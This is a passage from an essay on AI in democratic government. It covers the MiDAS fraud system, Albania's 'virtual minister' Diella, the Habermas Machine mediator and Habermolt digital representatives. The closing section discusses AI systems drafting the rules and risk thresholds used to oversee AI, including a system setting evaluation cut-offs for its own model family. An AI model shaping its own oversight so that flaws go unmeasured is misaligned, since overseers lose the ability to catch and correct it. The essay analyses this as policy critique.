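Officials can also create a gap in accountability where none needs to exist. AI Futures describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to find unemployment benefit fraud. MacIntosh hoped for tireless and unbiased enforcement. MiDAS was tireless, but it led to false accusations against as many as 40,000 people, with heavy fines, and some of them lost their homes. The state had laid off many of the case workers who might have heard appeals. Politicians and officials then escaped accountability by blaming the system.

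Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call arrangements that let responsibility disappear "ethics sinks". They argue that ethics sinks always result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, so whoever builds one is negligent. Their model is the bureaucracy described by the sociologist Max Weber, in which officials carry out lawful orders as if they agreed with them and bear little of the blame. In a democracy this is acceptable because each chain of orders leads up to someone voters have elected.

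Such a chain works only if the people in it respond to penalties. Officials value their jobs, their promotions and their liberty, and so the law has a hold on them. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that an AI system can't be a link in the chain in its own right, though it can be part of the machinery that connects the people, as files and procedures are. They set three conditions for using one:

- People must keep clear and just lines of human accountability.
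- Those whose work the system supports must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly.
- The organisation must not introduce AI where it would reduce its capacity for legitimacy or for stewardship, the long-term care of public institutions.

The council could meet the first condition by naming a manager who answers for the rota and a councillor who answers for the manager. The second is harder to meet. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* reports that clerks in Poland are supposed to revise an AI system's recommendations on how to spend resources to raise employment, but question fewer than 1 percent of them. The low rate could mean that the recommendations are very good or that the clerks have stopped reading them.

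The third condition raises a point that arguments about accuracy miss. Schmitz and Bryson draw on Bernardo Zacka's claim that a public service benefits when its officials have different moral outlooks. A strict nurse and a lenient one correct each other, and either may refuse an outrageous instruction or tell a newspaper about it. If a home replaced their judgement with one system, the system would carry out the council's wishes more faithfully, whether the council was decent or cruel. The home would also depend on a supplier that might go bankrupt or raise its price.

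### When disaster is coming

The discussion so far has assumed that the council has time to argue. In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, Coeckelbergh (2021) considers a harder case, asking whether people facing climate disaster should submit to a green Leviathan, an AI that restricts their freedom in order to save them and the planet. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people without a government would live in such danger that they would do well to submit to an absolute ruler, whom he called Leviathan.

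The case is hard because nearly everyone shares the machine's goal. Delay may be fatal, and many of the people it would harm are too young to vote or not yet born. If a population has failed for decades to limit its emissions, its right to keep deliberating may look like a right to cause floods that drown other people.

An example of Estlund's seems to support the view that a machine's political decision could be legitimate. After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks she still has authority over him, because it would be wrong for him to withhold his consent. So authority doesn't always require actual agreement, and an emergency can give it to whoever is in a position to help.

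But the flight attendant's orders concern bandages and stretchers, everyone can see what the orders are for, and her authority ends when the ambulances arrive. A climate emergency would last for generations. If the machine also judged when the danger was over, nobody could be sure of getting power back from it.

Agreeing on the goal also doesn't settle how to reach it. A government could meet the same limit on emissions by restricting flights, beef or the heating of large houses, and each plan would affect a nursing home that keeps its rooms at 23 degrees for frail residents very differently. Climate scientists can show that all three plans reach the limit, but their findings don't determine who should give up what. People who disagree about this aren't denying the emergency, and they wouldn't be wrong to withhold consent from a machine that had decided it for them.

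In an emergency, a machine can therefore legitimately use narrow powers that people grant in advance and can withdraw. Electricity grids already cut off some customers automatically when the supply is about to collapse, because no committee could meet in time. People can decide beforehand which districts lose power first, make sure hospitals aren't among them, and hold an inquiry afterwards. An emergency would not justify giving a machine general power over how people live, for as long as the machine determined. Coeckelbergh also rejects the authoritarian answer. He argues that freedom is more than being left alone, since it depends on relationships and on conditions in which humans and other beings can flourish. He would have AI help people build a common world.

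### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025), Diella would oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, which was vulnerable to corruption. Rama's reasoning was a popular version of the case for machine rule. He told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, in an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). He called Albania a country of cousins, where completely fair dealings are hard to achieve.

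People had tried to put AI into politics before Diella. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* mentions a YouTuber who petitioned in 2017 to put Alisa, Yandex's virtual assistant, on the ballot for president of Russia, but apparently never tried to submit the candidacy. Diella, which had the support of Albania's prime minister, started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* cites the government's figure of 972,000 interactions by that September. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

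Diella received no legal powers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet. A decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The same report says that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement was constitutional, he did not call it a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

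The presentation suggested otherwise. On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video of Diella in traditional dress. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," the avatar said, and opposition members walked out. A month later, DW found no evidence that the system decided anything. An IT expert called it "just a chatbot", and the government hadn't disclosed its training data, its code or who supervised it.

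The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the government and wants a million euros in damages. She had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but says nobody asked her about appearing as a minister. Strangers now call her Diella in the street. Ta Nea reports that a court in Tirana refused to order the avatar's immediate suspension but allowed her case to go ahead. The government denies misusing her likeness.

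Prosecutors, meanwhile, were investigating AKSHI. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026), relaying work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that they accused senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They had charged the agency's director and deputy director, though nobody had been indicted. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations remain unproven, but they show that Rama's argument leaves out the people who build a program, choose its data and maintain it, who have personal ties even if the program does not.

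Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers challenged the decrees in Albania's Constitutional Court, which rejected their request on 8 October 2026, leaving the decrees in force. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court held that AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. But it also held that the decrees weren't the kind of general rule it could review, and that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute over powers.

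The court published its reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality that can't act independently and serves as an instrument for processing data. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court added that responsibility always stays with the body or official the law empowers, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. Public bodies that use AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. These requirements are close to those of Schmitz and Bryson.

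Two judges dissented. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they argued that the court should have examined the merits, because a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and presenting Diella as one could not be treated as merely a matter of image. They have a point. The majority protected the legal rule on who decides, but citizens also need to know who that is, and a government that calls a chatbot a minister makes it harder for them to know whom to blame.

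Diella's work in procurement has been slow to start. In August 2026, IntelliNews reported that the government still hadn't fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. In November, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). On the same occasion, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him as saying that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that losing bidders could check every page of it by hand.

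Albania has therefore not tested rule by a machine. It tested whether a government could announce such rule, while under the law authority kept returning to a human being. Rama's promise of manual checks is a sensible retreat from the original idea. A losing bidder will want to know why she lost, and the fact that the machine has no relatives to favor doesn't explain that.

### What people say they would accept

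Surveys give mixed results on how people would feel about AI having a larger role in government than a chatbot's. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, published in 2024, surveyed 703 people in Israel during the conflict over the government's planned court reforms. Left-wing respondents, whose side was out of power, were more favourable to AI in government than right-wing ones. The left may be fonder of technology, but people may also find a machine more appealing when they dislike the ministers it would replace.

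In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of the seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. In Europe, 51 percent were in favour. Support was about two thirds in Spain, but about two thirds of British respondents were against. Three quarters of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 percent of Americans opposed it. The respondents had no particular algorithm to consider, and someone who is tired of politicians can say yes without thinking about who would write the code.

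In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich had 572 people judge decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants thought the politicians' existing procedure gave citizens the most say. They rated the mixed arrangement no worse than politicians alone on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to regard decisions by the AI system alone as illegitimate.

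Results like these can show a government what it could introduce without a revolt. Social scientists who follow Weber often use "legitimacy" to mean this kind of acceptance, people's belief that their rulers have a right to rule. But that belief can be mistaken. Many subjects of absolute kings believed that God had appointed their kings, but their believing it didn't make it true. Conversely, a council may have the right to collect a tax that most of the town hates.

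Acceptance by some people also gives the others little reason to accept the machine's authority. If 51 percent of the town would be content with a machine, the other 49 percent can still ask what gives it authority over them, just as the resident asked about her nurse. People who lose an election have an answer to a similar question, because they had an equal vote and a chance to argue beforehand, and they will have another chance later. A poll gives them none of these. A referendum on letting the program set the rota would come much closer to giving the program authority. The losers would then have reason to respect the result, as long as they could understand what the program was doing, knew who was responsible for it, and could campaign to take the power back.

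## Can AI systems deliberate between citizens, or in their place?

Most of the nursing home's residents are too ill to attend council meetings, so they can't argue their case before a vote. An AI mediator could include residents who can still write or dictate an opinion, and an AI representative could stand in for the rest. Researchers have built both kinds of system but have much more evidence about mediators.

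### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who studied how public argument can lead people to agree. It works like a human mediator who talks to each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

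In the experiments, groups of about five people considered questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions averaged 65 words. A language model then drafted sixteen candidate statements, and a smaller model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The program counted these predicted rankings as votes and kept the winner, then repeated the process so that people had several statements to compare.

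The participants themselves voted for the first time at this point, by ranking the statements. They then criticized the winning statement in writing, again in private. The program used the criticisms to draft new statements, which the participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the winners of the two rounds. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

At the nursing home, a nurse might write that robots must not put anyone out of work. A daughter might write that her father fell twice in March and waited an hour for help each time, and a resident might write that she won't have a machine in her bedroom. The program might propose that the home lease robots for lifting, keep two nurses on each floor, and send no robot into a bedroom without the resident's consent. The nurse could then object that her floor now has three nurses, so one of them would lose their job. A good revision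 would have to address that job loss openly.

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed. The small model that predicted the rankings also did better than a much larger general-purpose model, because the researchers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings.

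### Counting the rankings

The program counts rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the options two at a time. Suppose nine people are choosing between adopting the robots (A), trying them for a year (B) and refusing them (C). Four rank the options A-B-C, three C-B-A, and two B-C-A.

Option A has the most first choices. But five of the nine people prefer option B, the trial, to adopting the robots, and six prefer it to refusing them. The Schulze method therefore picks B, because it always picks an option that beats every other one head to head. Sometimes no option does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three options, the method then effectively ignores the narrowest of those wins. The method also prevents near-copies of an option from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model may draft five slightly different versions of the same idea.

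Two other familiar and reasonable rules would pick the other two options from the same nine rankings. If the option with the most first choices won, the home would adopt the robots. If the council eliminated the option with the fewest first choices and passed those votes to each voter's next preference, B would drop out, C would beat A by five votes to four, and the home would refuse the robots. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has some influence over the result, although Tessler and colleagues can fairly point out that a stated voting rule is easier to inspect than the inside of a language model.

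The example also shows how much can depend on one wrong prediction. Suppose one of the two people who rank the options B-C-A is a retired bus driver. He writes that he has always liked new technology but would want to see the robots working first, and would rather have none than be stuck with bad ones. If the model gives too much weight to his opening remark about liking new technology, it may predict A-B-C.

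| Comparison | True rankings | Bus driver misreported |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 to 5 | 5 to 4 |
| A against C | 4 to 5 | 5 to 4 |
| B against C | 6 to 3 | 6 to 3 |

Now A beats both rivals, so the home adopts the robots. Nothing in the count looks wrong, since A appears to have a majority of first choices.

In the Habermas Machine, such a mistake affects only which statements people see. The bus driver still ranks them himself, and he can write that nobody has mentioned a trial. But he can't vote for a statement the program has discarded, and he might not think of it on his own.

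The follow-up paper warns that the predictions may be worse for some people, such as those who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. It suggests showing people the predictions so they can correct them, or asking a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. A nursing home would need both, because some residents could only dictate a sentence or two to a busy nurse.

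The system also relies on people to write honestly. A nurse who would accept a trial might claim that she would resign over any robot, hoping to move the statement closer to her view. People exaggerate in ordinary meetings too, but there somebody who knows her can point out that she told him something different.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the program with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the program's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent.

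The program had a real but modest advantage over the human mediators, who were amateurs. The experiment also left out the round of criticism, so it compared only single drafts written from a handful of short opinions. A professional mediator could have asked participants about the experiences behind their opinions, or noticed that someone had stopped talking. The program's statements were about a fifth longer than the human ones (126 words against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people who hadn't taken part judged the program's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

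The round of criticism seems to have helped. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the program used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher than those that didn't.

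The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. But participants said their view hadn't changed in 60 percent of rounds, and had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent.

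Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not become less divided, so reading other people's views was not enough. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement had beaten the program's. Perhaps a good statement of what people share brings them together, whether a person or a program writes it.

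Whether the council should want its town to converge depends on how it happens. People in the experiments moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Yet the statements also reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average. The researchers measured influence by placing each text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. By that measure, minorities had 29 percent of the influence on the first statement and 36 percent on the one revised after criticism. So a resident in the minority might find her objection in the final text even as her neighbours move towards the majority view.

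The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts, and the program doesn't check facts. If everyone at the nursing home believed that the robot could lift a 120-kilo man when its limit was 90, the agreed statement might repeat the mistake.

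### Mapping disagreement

Some tools map where people agree and disagree instead of looking for a shared statement. On Pol.is, an online platform, people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which ones all the groups support.

At the nursing home, it might find that one group, mostly relatives, wants robots in the corridors as soon as possible, while another, mostly residents and nurses, doesn't. It might also find that nearly everyone in both groups wants a person to answer the alarm after midnight. The councillors would learn where the town agrees and disagrees, and nobody would have to endorse a text that obscures the disagreement.

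However, a vote on a short statement doesn't record the voter's reasons. Two people may both reject the robots, one because she fears for her job and the other because a machine frightened her in hospital. Tessler and colleagues think that tools built around such votes can miss the reasoning people need to find agreement. The council might want to start with the map, to find out what the dispute is about, and then use a mediator only for the parts on which people seem willing to change their positions.

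### A stand-in for an absent person

Both kinds of tool still need people to write or vote. A digital representative does this for them, so it needs some standard for speaking on another person's behalf. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. They trained language models to do this in groups seeking consensus, and report that it is feasible.

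The definition suits an election better than a discussion. Suppose one of the nine voters ranks the options A-B-C, but her representative reports A-C-B. The trial would still beat each rival by five votes to four, so the representative would pass the test. But it would have told the council that she would rather refuse the robots than try them, when she thinks the opposite. She might mind being misrepresented a great deal, especially in front of her daughter.

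In 2026 a small team opened Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for the people who sign up. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first interviews its user about her values and stores what it learns in a text file, which serves as its memory. At regular intervals the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory good enough. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in her name, without asking her. She can also send it into a particular discussion, but it then interviews her about the topic first.

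Agents may then propose statements for the whole group to adopt. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze method picks a winner. There are no rounds, so the winner can change whenever someone joins or edits something. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents review it, so the count temporarily includes preferences that neither the users nor their agents have formed.

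The user can later edit her agent's memory, opinion and ranking, or withdraw the opinion. A weekly email shows her the one action the agent has taken on her behalf that a language model rated most likely to misrepresent her.

In the Habermas Machine, the bus driver's ballot replaces the model's prediction as soon as he votes, whereas on Habermolt the agent's ranking counts as his ballot unless he notices that it is wrong.

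### Do the agents sound like their users?

When Low and colleagues analysed the site, it had hosted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. They compared the opinions within each discussion using a standard measure of text similarity, with a maximum score of 1. The 766 opinions that agents had written from memory alone averaged 0.745. The 33 that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, so they differed more from one another. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

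This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. Thirty-three opinions are very few, and people who complete an interview on a topic may have more unusual views about it than people who don't. Some users may simply have agreed. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the users what they thought and compare their answers with what the agents wrote.

Still, it is hard to believe that two thirds of the people in a discussion would have opened with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own tendencies on a topic shape the opinion when it lacks information about the user. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike (0.747). Opinions based on longer memories were, if anything, slightly more similar to the rest.

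Representatives that all lean the same way don't correct one another's mistakes. If the town had 9,000 people instead of nine, with the same three rankings in the same proportions, 5,000 would prefer a trial to adopting the robots and 4,000 would prefer the reverse. If representatives wrongly swapped this preference for a random tenth of the people on each side, the trial would still win, by 4,900 to 4,100. But if every mistake counted a supporter of the trial as a supporter of adoption, 501 mistakes would reverse the result, and the council would announce it as the whole town's considered view.

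### Agreeing on something useful

Low and colleagues also tested the quality of the winning statements. They took ten discussions from the site and compared its method with nine other ways of producing a shared statement. Two language models judged whether each statement fitted an agent's profile better than a plain summary did, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily an official could turn it into policy.

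The site's method scored highest on fitting the profiles, but its statements were vague. The two judges gave them average specificity ratings of 2.2 and 1.5, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements produced by a single request to a language model to be as specific as possible. At the nursing home, a vague statement might be "The home should protect safety and dignity at night", while a specific one might be "The manager will lease two lifting robots from 1 March and keep every nurse for a year". Everyone can support the vague statement because it doesn't decide anything about robots or staffing.

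The paper concludes that a statement can't do very well on both counts, and that agents don't recognise the specific statements as their own. One judge's verdicts strongly support this. It preferred the specific statement to the plain summary in only 26 percent of its clear verdicts, compared with 62 percent for the site's method. The other judge's figures were 87 and 93 percent, which would be a small loss for a statement the council could act on. It isn't clear how large the trade-off is, because there were only ten discussions, the two judges disagreed this much, and there were no users to ask.

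### Corrections that hardly anyone makes

Only eight of the 91 people whose opinions had come from an agent hosted on Habermolt had ever revised one. Perhaps the other 83 were satisfied, but many may never have looked. The Polish clerks hardly ever questioned an AI system's recommendations, but their job at least involved looking at each one, whereas Habermolt is designed to run without its users present.

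Some of the few users who sent corrections found that their agent had put their views too strongly, and changed its description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The site's instructions may have contributed to the overstatement, because they require agents to open with a clear claim and forbid words such as "however". Other users wanted to add a consideration the agent had left out. One couldn't follow the expert prose written in their name and asked for something simpler.

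A correction usually updated the agent's memory, but it didn't change opinions the agent had already given elsewhere. If a resident's agent had said in twenty discussions that she wanted a robot in her bedroom, she would have to find and fix all twenty statements. Mistakes therefore take more work to fix as an agent does more for someone. The site also can't distinguish between a user correcting her agent and a user changing her mind, and a council would want to know which had happened.

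Low and colleagues raise a further doubt about the whole approach. One reason for people to deliberate is that it may change what they want. On Habermolt, the agents do most of the discussing, so a user may learn nothing from a discussion in which she is counted as a participant.

### Is finding agreement the same as deliberating?

AI mediators face a similar complaint. Sætra, who defended an AI technocracy provided people keep control of its goals, criticises the Habermas Machine in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines people sitting alone in pods, each communicating only with the machine. He argues that this is not deliberation, because deliberation is a social process in which people build trust and come to understand one another, often through the friction that the machine removes. He also objects that the researchers measured agreement but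 not whether people came to respect those they had disagreed with.

Xiromeriti holds that deliberation requires people to respond to one another's reasons. If so, the Habermas Machine allows a limited form of it. The nurse who criticises a draft is responding to the daughter's worry about falls, as the program has worded it. But she can't ask the daughter anything, and the daughter never has to look at someone who may lose her job.

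Tessler and colleagues reply that people may be more honest when they don't have to face the group. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt one. This answers part of Sætra's objection, although these reports describe the process and don't measure how participants felt about each other. The follow-up paper concedes that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed to it don't trust one another. That would matter more at the nursing home than in an experiment with strangers, because the nurses and families will keep seeing each other for years.

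Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role. Working alone, they write two short texts and rank two sets of statements, and the machine does everything else. The machine is also built to produce agreement, so a discussion that ended in an honest stalemate would count as a failure. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas meant only that people who argue should be open to agreeing. He described actual consensus as unattainable, and any result has to remain open to challenge.

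The objection about agreement is partly right. The system selects statements by how much people are likely to endorse them, and people may well endorse a pleasant generality more readily than a blunt account of their disagreement. But Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can record a disagreement, for instance that the group accepts one point and is split on another. They also describe the system's statements as proposals that people may reject, and say that it isn't meant to make binding policy.

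Palomo Hernández also objects that participants had no control over the agenda, because a language model generated the questions in the experiments and the designers removed those likely to provoke offence. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but, as Palomo Hernández accepts, a group could use the same tool on its own questions. Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, because an earlier version added up how strongly each person was likely to agree. The 2024 version counts rankings instead, so nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly than others.

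A stronger point in the same article is that the Habermas Machine treats every participant as a separate individual and has no place for the parties, unions and associations that connect a small discussion to the wider public. Nurses who each write 65 words in private can't agree beforehand to insist on a guarantee against dismissals. Their union could insist on one, and could check two years later that the home had kept its word.

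### Who can come to the meeting?

The critics compare these tools with face-to-face argument, but few of the people affected by a decision ever get to take part in one. Citizens' assemblies are expensive and take up much of their members' time, so they stay small. Public consultations tend to over-represent people with time and confidence. The follow-up paper describes how Americans consulted for 20 years on a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the result, but many people who needed a kidney at the start could not have lived to see it.

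The London borough of Camden is trying to involve more people in discussing adult social care. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 residents answered an online question about what would matter most to them in such care. A random selection of 41 then discussed it in depth over three online sessions, and the wider public could comment on their ideas afterwards. So even in a trial designed to widen participation, only about one in thirty respondents took part in the discussion.

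Demos, a British think tank that runs the trial with several partners, also found some support for Sætra. Participants bonded with one another, and several said they would have liked to see each other's faces during the audio-only parts. People can evidently form such ties online, but Demos thinks the participants' first meeting on video was crucial.

A mediator could in principle let all 1,200 take part. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The program would find a shared statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. Everyone could check their own table's statement, which is much easier than checking whether one text fairly represents 1,000 opinions or includes some that nobody held. Nobody has yet shown that this works. A view held by only one person at each table could disappear at the first step,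 even though 100 people hold it.

The council could also use AI to prepare people for a discussion with one another. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. In some groups, participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own views without steering them. These groups then scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality than groups that hadn't reflected beforehand (by 0.31 standard deviations) or had reflected without help (by 0.27). The effect was clearest in groups that disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people on the other side, one of the outcomes Sætra found missing in the earlier research. These improvements are fairly small, but they didn't require replacing the discussion between people.

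Putting a chatbot into the conversation may add less. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charity, some with an AI facilitator in the chat. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without the facilitator, and people felt about equally well heard. Satisfaction was already high in the groups without a facilitator, which left little room for improvement.

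None of this helps a resident with advanced dementia, who can't prepare for a discussion or join one. The realistic alternative to an AI representative is a person who speaks for her. Her daughter has known her for fifty years, but also pays part of the fees and might prefer the cheaper plan. A night nurse knows what frightens the resident, but may be arguing for her own job. A program has no such financial stake, but if it has only a page of notes, it may fill the gaps with what a language model would say about almost anyone. The councillors could ask for all three accounts, along with anything the resident said herself while she still could, and when she said it. Where the accounts conflict, a councillor could spend a night at the home and see how she responds when a robot comes down the corridor.

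## Should AI systems help write the rules for AI?

If the council lets a program plan the night rota, it will also need rules on how often to review the plans, what counts as a bad result, and when the night manager may ignore a recommendation. The town clerk is busy and the program writes well, so she might ask it to draft them. Suppose the draft requires a review every six months and a special meeting whenever the number of falls rises by more than a tenth. The councillors find it clear and adopt it.

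Suppose the program undervalues residents' need for company. Its rotas leave them on their own, and its draft rules omit any measure of loneliness for the same reason, so every review will find that the home is doing well. If the program had instead misjudged how much a lifting robot can carry, the reviews would pick up the resulting accidents. A mistake about what matters is harder to catch because the program can write it into the rules that are meant to reveal it.

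Having a second program check the draft helps only if the two programs make different mistakes. Suppose the first program leaves out something important in one draft out of ten, and an independent checker misses one omission in ten. One draft in a hundred would then reach the council with an important omission. But if the checker is the same model and misses whatever it left out the first time, one draft in ten would still have one.

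Officials have long used new technology to govern new technology. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, gives the example of the telegraph, which offered them new ways to coordinate. Unlike the telegraph, AI systems can do some of the research, analysis and writing that governing involves. Caputo thinks everyone who works on AI governance probably relies on chatbots already, at least for research help and editing. He asks when people should go further and delegate decisions about how to govern AI to AI systems.

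### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo looks for an answer in administrative law, which governs public agencies. A legislature sets up an agency because it lacks the time and knowledge to decide, say, how strong an aircraft door must be. The agency's staff know more than the legislators who created it and the judges who review it. They may also drift from their purpose, for example by growing too friendly with the industry they regulate. People who delegate to an AI system that knows more than they do would face both problems, so Caputo suggests borrowing the methods American law uses to handle them.

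One way to guide whoever receives delegated power is to state a principle they must follow. Since 1928 the US Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The law at issue in the 1928 case let the president adjust import duties to equalise production costs at home and abroad. A company that told an AI system to "write good safety rules" would give it much less guidance.

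A principle is not enough when Congress delegates "major questions"; it has to be extremely explicit about what it is handing over. Caputo suggests that people might similarly design critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI themselves, or let AI systems work on them only under close instruction and supervision. He picks out these matters because lives depend on them, whereas Moor wanted to reserve decisions about basic values for people.

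Agencies must also give reasons, which lets judges supervise experts whose science they can't assess. In 1983 the Supreme Court reviewed the transport department's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The department argued that manufacturers would comply by fitting belts that people could detach. The Court found that the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could notice this without knowing how to design an airbag. The reasons must also be the agency's true ones, not a plausible justification its lawyers think up later.

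Before an agency adopts a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and take them into account. This improves rules because the people affected often know things that the agency doesn't. For example, a night nurse may know which residents can't hear an alarm. Caputo thinks that this process also makes rules more legitimate and that AI systems involved in making rules should have to address what people say about them.

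Finally, courts can overturn an agency's actions. For forty years they also deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, until the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that this gave agencies too much autonomy. An AI system that interpreted its own instructions would raise the same problem. If the council's program could interpret "review residents' welfare" to mean counting falls, the instruction would hardly limit what the program did.

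### Setting a risk threshold

Caputo applies his analysis, which he calls preliminary, to a few cases. In one, an AI company has to decide when to run a comprehensive evaluation of a system's risks. This requires understanding what the system can do and how dangers might arise in fields as different as biology and cybersecurity. Caputo thinks the company could reasonably let an AI system research and propose the threshold, as long as it has clear guidance and follows a set process.

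For example, the company's board could write the principle that a full evaluation must begin before any version could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An AI system could then study earlier versions and recommend a cut-off score, out of 100 on a quick biology test, for starting the full evaluation. It would list its evidence and the cut-offs it rejected. Outside scientists would comment on the proposal, and a named executive would accept or reject it.

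Suppose that a cut-off of 40 would lead to twelve full evaluations a year and a cut-off of 60 to five. Each evaluation takes six weeks of work, so the higher cut-off saves 42 weeks, but it adds a 1 in 100 chance that the company will release a dangerous version without a full evaluation. If the system recommends 60, it implies that such a release is no worse than 4,200 weeks of evaluation. The board's principle contains no numbers, because it leaves open how sure the company has to be. The principle might be perfectly intelligible to a court and still leave the most important part of the choice to the system. The board would do better to ask for the evaluation time and risk at several cut-offs and choose among them.

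The example also shows why it is hard to reserve critical thresholds for people while delegating the rest. A critical threshold is a level of danger at which a company has to stop or add safeguards. However carefully people set it, it would have no effect if the cut-off for a full evaluation were so high that nobody measured the danger. Caputo says that the decision to accept or reject the proposal "might still need to rest with an accountable human". "Might" is too weak for a threshold that determines whether anyone looks for danger. If the proposal comes from the same family of systems that the company has to evaluate, the executive also has a reason to get a proposal from another source.

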